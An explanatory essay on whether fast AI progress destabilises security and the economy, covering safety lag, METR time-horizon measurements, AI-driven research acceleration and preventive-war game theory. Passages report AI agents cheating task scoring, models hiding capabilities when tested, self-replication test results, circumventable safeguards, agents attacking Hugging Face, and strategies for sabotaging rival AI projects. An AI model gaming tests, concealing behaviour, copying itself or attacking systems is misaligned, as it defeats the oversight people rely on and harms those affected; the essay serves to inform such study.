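# Is rapid AI progress destabilising? The arguments about security and the economy, and the technical work meant to reduce the risk

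## The argument and its terms

The argument that rapid progress in artificial intelligence is destabilising is roughly that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people are learning to make them dependable, and that states, companies and markets need more time to adjust than this pace allows. David Dalrymple gave a short version of it to the Guardian in early January 2026, when he was a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. He was working on ways to use AI safely in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

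According to NDTV's report of the interview, *AI Advancing Too Fast?*, Dalrymple warned governments not to assume that advanced systems are reliable. He said the science needed to make them reliable would probably not arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and the next best course was to "control and mitigate the downsides". He thought it realistic that within five years machines would do most economically valuable work better and more cheaply than people. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes the phrase at issue here, from his warning that progress getting ahead of safety could lead to "destabilisation of security and economy". He called for more technical work on understanding and controlling how advanced systems behave. He accepted that progress "could actually be good", as many people building these systems hope, but he thought the risk was very high and civilisation was mostly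 unaware of it.

Someone can think extinction very unlikely and still expect a rough decade for banks, armies and job-seekers. In the same month, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. A dialogue from that January, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, describes his growing hope that some systems are already aligned enough (disposed, roughly, to act well) to be worth working with. In the spring he handed his programme to a colleague, Nora Ammann, as ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) records. By July his estimate had dropped below 5%, he said in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, but he still expected fast progress, some rogue AI, and a period that would probably be bad for a lot of people.

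### Frontier models and agents

The argument is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes them as the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, with the most hazardous and unpredictable capabilities. The term is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model because a better one has appeared, without losing any of its abilities.

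A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that gives it a goal. The program carries out each action the model proposes, such as opening a web page or running a command, then feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next action. Developers quickly adapted GPT-4, an early case, to browse the web, design and execute chemistry experiments, and use other software. Agents matter to an argument about speed because they can take many steps before a person looks at any of them. Bengio and colleagues argue that as such systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries may have to cut back on expensive human checking or lose to competitors who do.

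### What "destabilising" means

To destabilise a system is to make it less able to absorb a shock and return to working order. A claim that AI is destabilising therefore needs to name the system and the kind of shock. For example, "AI destabilises the economy" is too vague to test unless it is narrowed to something like "AI trading makes it harder for the bond market to recover from a sudden wave of selling".

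Larger or more frequent shocks do not automatically meet this definition, since they do not in themselves make the system weaker. But frequency matters once shocks arrive faster than the system recovers. Suppose a hospital needs six weeks to restore its computers after an attack. It can cope with one attack a year, but if attacks come every month, each one hits before the last repair is finished. The hospital then never gets back to orderly working, even though its defences are no worse than before.

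Great changes are not always destabilising. An industry can disappear over forty years, mostly through retirement, without causing a crisis. Some very bad outcomes are also stable. Bengio and colleagues worry that AI in the hands of a few powerful actors could cement global inequities, and a government with perfect surveillance might survive almost any shock. So proving that AI progress destabilises something would not settle whether the change was bad, which is one way to make sense of Dalrymple's remark that it might turn out well.

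### The five premises

Dalrymple's remark is a conclusion with most of its steps missing. Written out, the argument needs these:

1. The capabilities of AI systems grow faster than the measures that make those systems dependable or contain their harms.
2. Security and economic arrangements depend on people having time to notice a change and respond to it.
3. Fast AI progress uses up that time.
4. The resulting harm spreads, or is hard to reverse.
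5. Technical work can narrow the gap between capability and safety soon enough to matter.

The first four support the conclusion that progress of this kind is destabilising. The case for more technical work also needs the fifth.

Premise 1 can be true even if safety improves every year. Windows on Theory's blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement does not match the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect this gap. A company can make its models more capable by using more computing power, but the open problems in safety need separate research, and some need a breakthrough.

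Premise 2, that arrangements depend on time to respond, is close to a truism unless it specifies how much time. A software company has to write a patch and its customers have to install it; a ministry has to notice that an occupation is shrinking before it can pay for retraining. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an essay by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that about fifty years separated the first scientific warnings about global warming from the Paris Agreement. Climate policy may be an unfairly slow example, since governments have also rescued banks over a weekend. The premise therefore has to be argued separately for each system.

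80,000 Hours also distinguishes how soon extremely capable systems will exist from how quickly they will transform the world once they do, and both bear on premise 3. A long wait followed by an abrupt transition calls for different preparations from a short wait followed by decades of slow adoption. 80,000 Hours concedes that shortages of computing power, energy or data could slow both, as could physical, legal or political work that resists automation. The time regulators and workforces have to adapt depends on how quickly effects spread outside the laboratory, which can be much slower than progress inside it.

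The argument depends on premise 4 more than it may seem to. If society could always repair the damage once a safeguard was ready, the lag would do little lasting harm. A bank can reverse a mistaken payment, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, and Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility of AI systems that copy themselves across the world's servers as computer worms do.

Premise 5 could mean that technical work can make AI systems reliable in time, or only that it can limit the damage. Dalrymple accepts only the weaker claim. He told the Guardian that the science to make systems reliable was unlikely to come in time, and that limiting the damage is what people "may be able to do in time". Bengio and colleagues do not know whether technical work can solve the underlying problems in time, and they say that extreme governance measures would be needed if safety stays too difficult.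 Someone who accepts the diagnosis but rejects premise 5 therefore has a reason to slow AI down, but little reason to fund laboratories. Dalrymple's plan once relied on both slowing AI and technical work. It assumed that states would coordinate so that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous used a safe method. In the July interview he said that a deal to slow the frontier was no longer feasible and that his method would come too late to keep dangerous superintelligence from existing, which leaves him relying almost entirely on limiting the damage.

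### Four things that "rapid" runs together

People who call AI progress rapid may mean that AI systems are already very capable, that their capabilities are growing quickly, that the progress is surprising, or that some actors have these capabilities and others don't. Any of these can be true without the others, and a remedy for one may not address the rest.

The level of capability is what AI systems can do at a given date. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be dangerous whether it took two years to develop or fifty. Slower progress would postpone that danger without removing it. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows.

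The rate is how quickly the level rises. It matters even under rules of that kind, because inspectors, tests and countermeasures must be ready when AI reaches the milestone, and the rate determines how much time people have to prepare them.

Surprise is the distance between what people expected and what happened. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. ARIA responded by abandoning a funding competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple was a specialist who followed the measurements closely, and ARIA lets its directors change course. Most public bodies would be slower to notice and to respond. Fast progress may surprise nobody if everyone has plotted the trend, and even when progress is slow, developers can fail to discover an ability until after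 release.

Unequal possession means that one company, state or faction has a capability before others do. 80,000 Hours fears that a small group with a vast AI workforce could gain unprecedented power because it would need far fewer people's cooperation. This can happen at any pace of AI progress. Reducing one concern can also make another worse. Publishing a powerful model spreads the capability more evenly, but it also gives criminals a higher level of it. A pause by one company slows progress slightly, but it may give the lead to a less careful rival.

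### The arithmetic of lag

Safety lag is the time between the arrival of a capability and the arrival of measures that make it dependable or contain its harms. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *d* months and the matching safeguard arrives *L* months late. In the meantime there are *L/d* doublings, so the measure grows by a factor of

2^(*L/d*).

NDTV reports a doubling every eight months in some areas, citing the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The last column below shows what would happen if that doubling time halved.

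| Safety lag | Growth at an 8-month doubling | Growth at a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 18 months | 4.8 times | 23 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 64 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period. To hold growth at 4.8 times under the faster trend, engineers would have to build the safeguard in nine months instead of 18. They could also shorten the lag by starting early. If they begin 18 months of work a year before the capability appears, the lag is only six months. But starting early requires a correct forecast, so the lag is longer when a capability arrives unexpectedly, even if the rate of progress stays the same.

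The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which may not hold. According to Mint, Dalrymple expected that by late 2026 AI systems would be able to automate a full day of research and development work, and so accelerate AI progress. In that case *d* would shrink during the wait and the table would understate the growth. Shortages of chips or electricity would tend to lengthen *d*.

The same expression gives the size of a lead. A developer six months ahead of its rival scores 1.7 times as high on the measure if the measure doubles every eight months, and 2.8 times as high if it doubles every four. When progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability.

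All these factors apply to a score, so doubling it may multiply the danger many times over or not increase it at all. Suppose an attack needs ten steps in a row to succeed, each with the same independent chance. If a model manages each step 40% of the time, the whole attack works about once in 9,500 attempts. At 80%, it works about once in nine, roughly a thousand times as often. But if the attacker lacks some physical material that no model can supply, the same doubling may add no danger.

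Bengio and colleagues write that testers can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. They add that capability is only part of risk, which also depends on how the model tends to behave and how vulnerable the society around it is. NDTV reports, for example, that two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time in the AI Security Institute's tests of self-replication, the ability of a system to copy itself, though the institute stressed that a worst case was unlikely in everyday conditions. The 23 in the table therefore measures how far a system may have advanced while its safeguard was being developed, and does not mean that the world is 23 times less safe.

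### Two senses of "verification"

Much of the technical work proposed in response goes by the name of verification, which covers two quite different activities.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, called its specification. Consider a program that sorts lists of numbers. A tester can run it on a thousand lists and find no mistake, whereas a proof covers every possible list. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page warns that AI agents now write software far faster than human engineers can, and that the ability to check that software has not kept up. However, a proof is only as good as its specification. If the sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as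 the input.

Agreement verification means checking that a company or state keeps a promise about its AI development, for example a promise not to train models above a certain size. The checker has no complete text to examine, and the party being checked may be hiding something. Dalrymple said in the July interview that nuclear weapons leave traces in the air and in the ground, but a data centre can sit under a mountain. A government could have flawless proofs about the software in every data centre it has declared and still be running an undeclared one.

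## Is progress outrunning safety measures?

The ideal test of premise 1 would plot the growth of capabilities against the growth of safety. Researchers have a reasonable measure of capabilities, at least for software work, but nothing comparable for safety, so the test has to rely partly on indirect evidence.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI agents are improving. The measure, called the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent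 then attempts each task six times. METR checks for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the left side to 80% gives *t* = *h*/4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a hundredth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, but someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised would probably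 care about them most.

A 16-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and agents usually finish faster. METR's human testers come to each task without background, as a new hire would, and the tasks have clear goals that a program can score, so the figure does not mean that an agent can do two days of an experienced employee's job. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

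### How fast the horizon has grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, reported that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the estimates with 228 tasks instead of 170. An early version of GPT-4 came out at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour, GPT-5 at about three and a half hours and Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the exact values have since moved. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts:

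| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered METR's estimates for the oldest models and raised them for recent ones, including a 55% increase for GPT-5.

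The same multiple of the time horizon can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to thirty therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth in horizon between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within the two-to-thirty-minute range, so even if the doubling time had stayed constant after that, models would have been gaining ability faster than before.

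On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the plausible range for this measurement ran from under three hours to about twelve.

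On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added far longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

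METR's test is itself a safety measure, since regulators and companies need to know what a model can do before they can decide how to contain it. Safety lag can therefore be measured in this case. The November update came 196 days after the May notice. By the lag formula, the horizon would have doubled in that time at the slowest rate in the table and grown by a factor of 4.6 at the fastest.

Work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents meet a stricter standard, 80% success, only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an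 adjustment in their favour, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores to METR's scale give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

These numbers are compatible, because an agent can finish nearly half of a set of long jobs and still fail too many short ones to be dependable. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. His evidence weakens forecasts that agents will soon do months of research unaided, but it is little reassurance about safety, because an agent that often fails at ordinary work needs more supervision.

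### Why safety has no matching measure

A matching measure of safety would rise as AI becomes safer, mean the same thing from year to year, and be hard to fake. The obvious candidate is how often a model does something harmful, though no number of good runs can prove that it will never do something terrible. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 consecutive uses without a failure, under the same conditions as real use. Some measures of alignment do improve with each generation of models, as the Windows on Theory post pointed out, but a better average is weak evidence about rare and severe failures.

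The model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries as a companion to the International AI Safety Report, calls capabilities and behaviours that undermine control a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Its priorities include evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and might hide what it can do.

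Another possible measure is the number of hours a skilled attacker needs to get past a model's safeguards. It has the advantage of using hours, as METR does. But once one attacker publishes a method, everyone else may need only minutes, so the measure can fall suddenly without any change in the model. It also leaves out accidents and misbehaviour by the model itself.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose combining several imperfect measures. They want companies to test AI on safety research and capabilities research separately, survey staff in both areas about how much AI helps them, and count incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or controls. They note that much is still unknown, including whether safety teams gain as much from AI tools as other teams do and how often mistakes introduced by AI escape human review. Until companies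 publish such figures, nobody can settle premise 1 by comparing trend lines.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The comparison could change quickly if AI takes over more of the research that produces better AI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), breaks recent growth into three factors. Each year, hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on computing power, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of it. Together, these multiply to growth of about 11 times a year. AI agents affect the algorithms most directly, by writing code and running experiments. A better algorithm produces a more capable model, or lets a company run more copies of a model on the same chips, and those copies can then do more research.

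This loop runs away if the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If the first doubling of capability takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months. If each takes 125% as long instead, progress slows down. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems, frictions usually slow such growth well before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

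The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large gain in speed from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR derived 1.97 from one of its indicators.

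METR then spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main result, that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Its overall estimate, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that the pace was about twice the earlier rate, but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

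Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Such a gain is hard to square with a mere doubling of progress unless much of the work stays slow. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the steps by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If *s* = 12, *f* must be about 55% for a doubling. The staff may also have overestimated their own productivity, as people can when they report it themselves.

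Some acceleration at Anthropic looks well supported, but how much of it AI caused is much less certain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speedup might show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair worry, but it leaves the public with a conclusion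 it has to take largely on trust.

### Whether safety research speeds up too

If automating AI research sped up safety and capabilities work equally, it would not strengthen the case that progress is outrunning safety measures. Chan and colleagues argue that it may speed up safety work less, because safety is harder to measure. An automated researcher can try thousands of changes and keep those that raise a score. For many capabilities the score is trustworthy, because it depends on whether a program runs or a proof is correct. For safety, a change that makes a model hide its misbehaviour can raise the score as much as one that removes the misbehaviour.

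*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, offers some indirect support. It found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. The useless evaluations in METR's November test are further indirect support, since designing evaluations is a central part of safety work. As an illustration, imagine that AI speeds up 55% of capabilities research twelvefold but only 25% of safety research, because the rest of safety work takes judgment. Capabilities research would then go twice as fast and safety research 1.3 times as fast, so safety would fall further behind despite speeding up.

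AI agents can do some safety work in the same way that they improve other code. For example, a developer can score a filter on how many known attacks it blocks, and agents can revise the filter to raise its score. Chan and colleagues also describe ways automation could help people oversee research. Agents leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept, and researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check results. However, a company can have its researchers spend that time on capabilities instead.

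Companies can also assign more people to safety. At OpenAI, documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026 through hiring and transfers. They rose faster after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. This suggests that a company can move staff towards safety within months of an alarming incident, but it does not show whether safety research produced results any faster.

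Chan and colleagues note that people already take years to understand a new technology and work out a response, and that rapid progress could push governments into hasty or unenforceable rules. They acknowledge that it could also prompt reforms that would otherwise have stalled. METR's investigation shows how quickly development moves. It ran from mid-August to late October, and Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October.

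Setting thresholds in advance is meant to help safety measures keep up with progress, but somebody still has to decide when a model has crossed one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

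### Which safety measures lag

The Singapore Consensus says that AI capabilities, use and revenues are rising faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks. Its more detailed findings suggest that the nature of this gap varies by safeguard. It describes the science of safeguards against AI-generated child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature, and attributes the problem to slow standardisation and adoption. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents of other kinds. In these cases developers have not adopted safeguards that already exist. More laboratory research would do little to speed up adoption, though liability or regulation might do more.

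Safeguards against deliberate misuse are in a worse position. The contributors report that developers distribute models with advanced biological and chemical capabilities behind safeguards that people can consistently circumvent. They estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months. A refusal built into a closed model therefore delays unrestricted access to a similar capability by roughly that long. Safety then keeps up only if outside defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, are ready in time. Because prevention alone has not been enough, the contributors have made societal resilience a separate part of their research agenda.

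Some safety precautions for AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs, are fairly well understood, but the safety of many agents working together is still a research problem.

Premise 1 has the most support where people have to oversee AI systems that may conceal what they are doing. Developers already use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, and the Singapore contributors warn that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight. The contributors call for methods that researchers have yet to develop, so wider adoption of existing ones would not be enough. Faster AI research would make oversight harder, since agents would produce more work for people to check, and those people would have less first-hand knowledge of it.

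## How a fast shift in power can lead states to war

A state that expects a rival's AI to pull far ahead may be tempted to attack while it still has a good chance of winning. But war is ruinous for both sides, so the rival has a strong reason to offer a deal that the state would prefer to fighting. AI progress can therefore cause war only if a fast shift in power can make such offers fail, and political scientists have worked out how that can happen.

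### Why war needs explaining

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that wars destroy lives and wealth, so whatever settlement two states reach after fighting, both would have done better to reach it beforehand. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting, or an attacker's expectation of gaining more than it loses, explains why a state might prefer war to leaving things as they are, but not why it could find no bargain it preferred to war.

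*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) makes this precise with two states that divide a territory worth 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value. On average, then, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A, and A will accept an offer of that size. State B keeps 1 − *p*(1 − *d*) if it makes this offer, but can expect only (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) if it fights. The difference is *d*, the value that the war would destroy, so B should always make the offer, however large it is.

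Fearon thinks two things can prevent the deal. One is private information. States know their own strength and resolve better than their rivals do, and they have reasons to bluff, so one of them may offer too little. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later.

Powell argues that bluffing and uncertainty don't explain some wars well. After a few years of civil war, the two sides usually know each other's strength well, yet they keep fighting. In 1939 Britain was growing more certain of what Hitler wanted, and that made it more willing to fight. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle to a deal, learning more should have made peace more likely.

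### An illustration with two periods

This example uses invented numbers to show how the commitment problem works. Two states divide a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. A war in the first period settles who gets both prizes and costs each side 10. The declining state would win now with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to it. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to the rising state. War leaves the two states with a total of 180 instead of 200, so any division of the 200 that gives the declining state between 110 and 130 is at least as good as war for both.

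However, the rising state can hand over at most 100 in the first period. Anything more has to come in the second, when it will be stronger. This example assumes that the rising state then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as one side does in Powell's model, and that a war in the second period would be over the second prize only, with each side again losing 10. The rising state will therefore offer only what its rival could get by fighting.

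| Declining state's chance of winning next period | Value to it of fighting then | Most that peace can give it in total | Value to it of fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30 | 130 | 110 | Deal |
| 0.2 | 10 | 110 | 110 | Break-even |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 110 | War |

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.1, and the rising state promises to hand over 15 in the second period. Under that deal, the declining state would get 115 and the rising state 85, and both would be better off than in a war. But when the second period comes, the declining state has nothing to gain by fighting, so the rising state can keep the 15. The declining state foresees this and attacks, although nobody has bluffed and both sides know all the numbers.

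If the chance falls only to 0.4, the declining state can still threaten a war worth 30 to it, so it can count on concessions. The prizes, the losses from war and the present balance of strength are the same in both cases, so only the speed of the shift, meaning how far power moves before the states bargain again, decides between war and peace. How long a "period" lasts in practice depends on how quickly governments can renegotiate. If a treaty takes two years to agree, a technology that doubles every four months can shift power much further between bargains than one that doubles every eight months.

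The result also depends on which state makes the final offer in the second period. If the declining state made it, it could keep 20, because the rising state would accept 80 rather than fight. Peace could then give the declining state 120, and a deal would be possible even if its chance of winning fell to 0.1. The cost of war matters too. If war cost the declining state 40 instead of 10, fighting now would be worth only 80 to it, so it would prefer peace.

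Powell finds the same mechanism in two other kinds of conflict. When striking first brings a large advantage, each side's power depends on who moves first, so neither can trust the other to wait. And when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war, a state that makes a concession today is weaker in every later bargain. Advanced chips could be such a source of power.

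### Why AI might shift power quickly

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the best-known argument that AI could produce a shift of this size. Their main concern is a feedback loop in which AI does AI research. They imagine a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall gain were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The state that ran the loop might reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and use it to speed up every kind of military research. The roughly twofold speedup that METR found at Anthropic is far short of that tenfold gain, but rival states have to plan for what the loop might eventually produce.

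The United States and China lead in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. Each relies on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would make war between them extremely damaging. In the illustration, states stay at peace even when power is about to shift sharply, as long as war would do them enough damage. The most worrying AI capabilities are therefore those that might remove the ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could find submarines, locate mobile missile launchers or make missile defence work.

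A state that expected to lose its deterrent would have much more at stake than the second prize of 100. Suppose the second prize is worth 1,000 instead, war would do the declining state damage worth 40, and its chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Fighting now is then worth 620 to that state, and peace at most 160. Leaders who think they would lose more in a nuclear war than any rival could take from them would still hold back, but those who think their country's survival is already in danger might fight.

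History offers some evidence on both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, so states sometimes let a rival acquire a terrible weapon rather than go to war.

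In the illustration both states know how far power will shift, but with AI they would be guessing. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) addresses this difficulty. It is a collection of papers commissioned by RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One contributor, Karl Mueller, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. In the two-period illustration, though, a mistaken belief has to be fairly strong to cause war. If the declining state thinks its chance of winning will fall either to 0.1 or to 0.4, and war costs 10, it attacks only if it considers the larger fall more than two-thirds likely.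 If more were at stake, it would attack at a lower probability.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can prevent the shift in power without going to war. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it has little reason to try.

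The sabotage could start with spying, then move to covert interference, such as corrupting a model during training or making its chips fail more often. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the data centre, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the superpowers are already in this situation, but that it needs careful maintenance. It can keep the peace only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time, sabotage it, and stop the conflict from escalating.

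Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic that rivals could see the project. They say a spy would need only one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone to get into most AI companies. In the RAND volume, Miles Brundage cites an earlier RAND finding that frontier companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. But a spy who gets in still has to work out how close the project is to success. Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no visible indicators like missile counts, because much of the progress is in data, private code and private computing clusters. Brundage adds that outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has, but can't easily tell who controls it or what they are doing with it.

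Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge a project without such help, and soon enough for its government to act. If the service guessed wrong, the government could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a project that posed no threat.

The argument that sabotage would work is stronger for physical attacks than for cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Whether cyberattacks alone could stop a project is less clear, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*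 (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper cites several critics of MAIM, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Sabotage may not last, because a developer can restore a damaged model from a backup and close the gap that let the attacker in. Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but the covert attacks they favour work best when the victim takes them for ordinary faults. A state that learns exactly how its rivals could attack can also prepare for it. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, and then there may be no obvious target.

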